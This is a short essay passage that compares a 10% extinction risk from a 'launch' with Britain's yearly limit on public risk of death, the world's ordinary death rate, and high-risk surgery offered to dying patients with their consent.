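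A 10% extinction risk is 1,000 times Britain's yearly limit on the public's risk of death. That comparison alone is unfair to the launch, because people living near a chemical plant don't stand to gain a cure for ageing from it. The world's ordinary death rate, about 0.77% a year, is also 77 times the limit, and a successful launch could prevent most of those deaths.

Medicine is a closer comparison, since the person who takes the risk also stands to gain extra years of life. Doctors sometimes offer a dying patient an operation with a risk of death far above any limit set for factories or aircraft. But they offer it to one patient at a time, and the patient can refuse.
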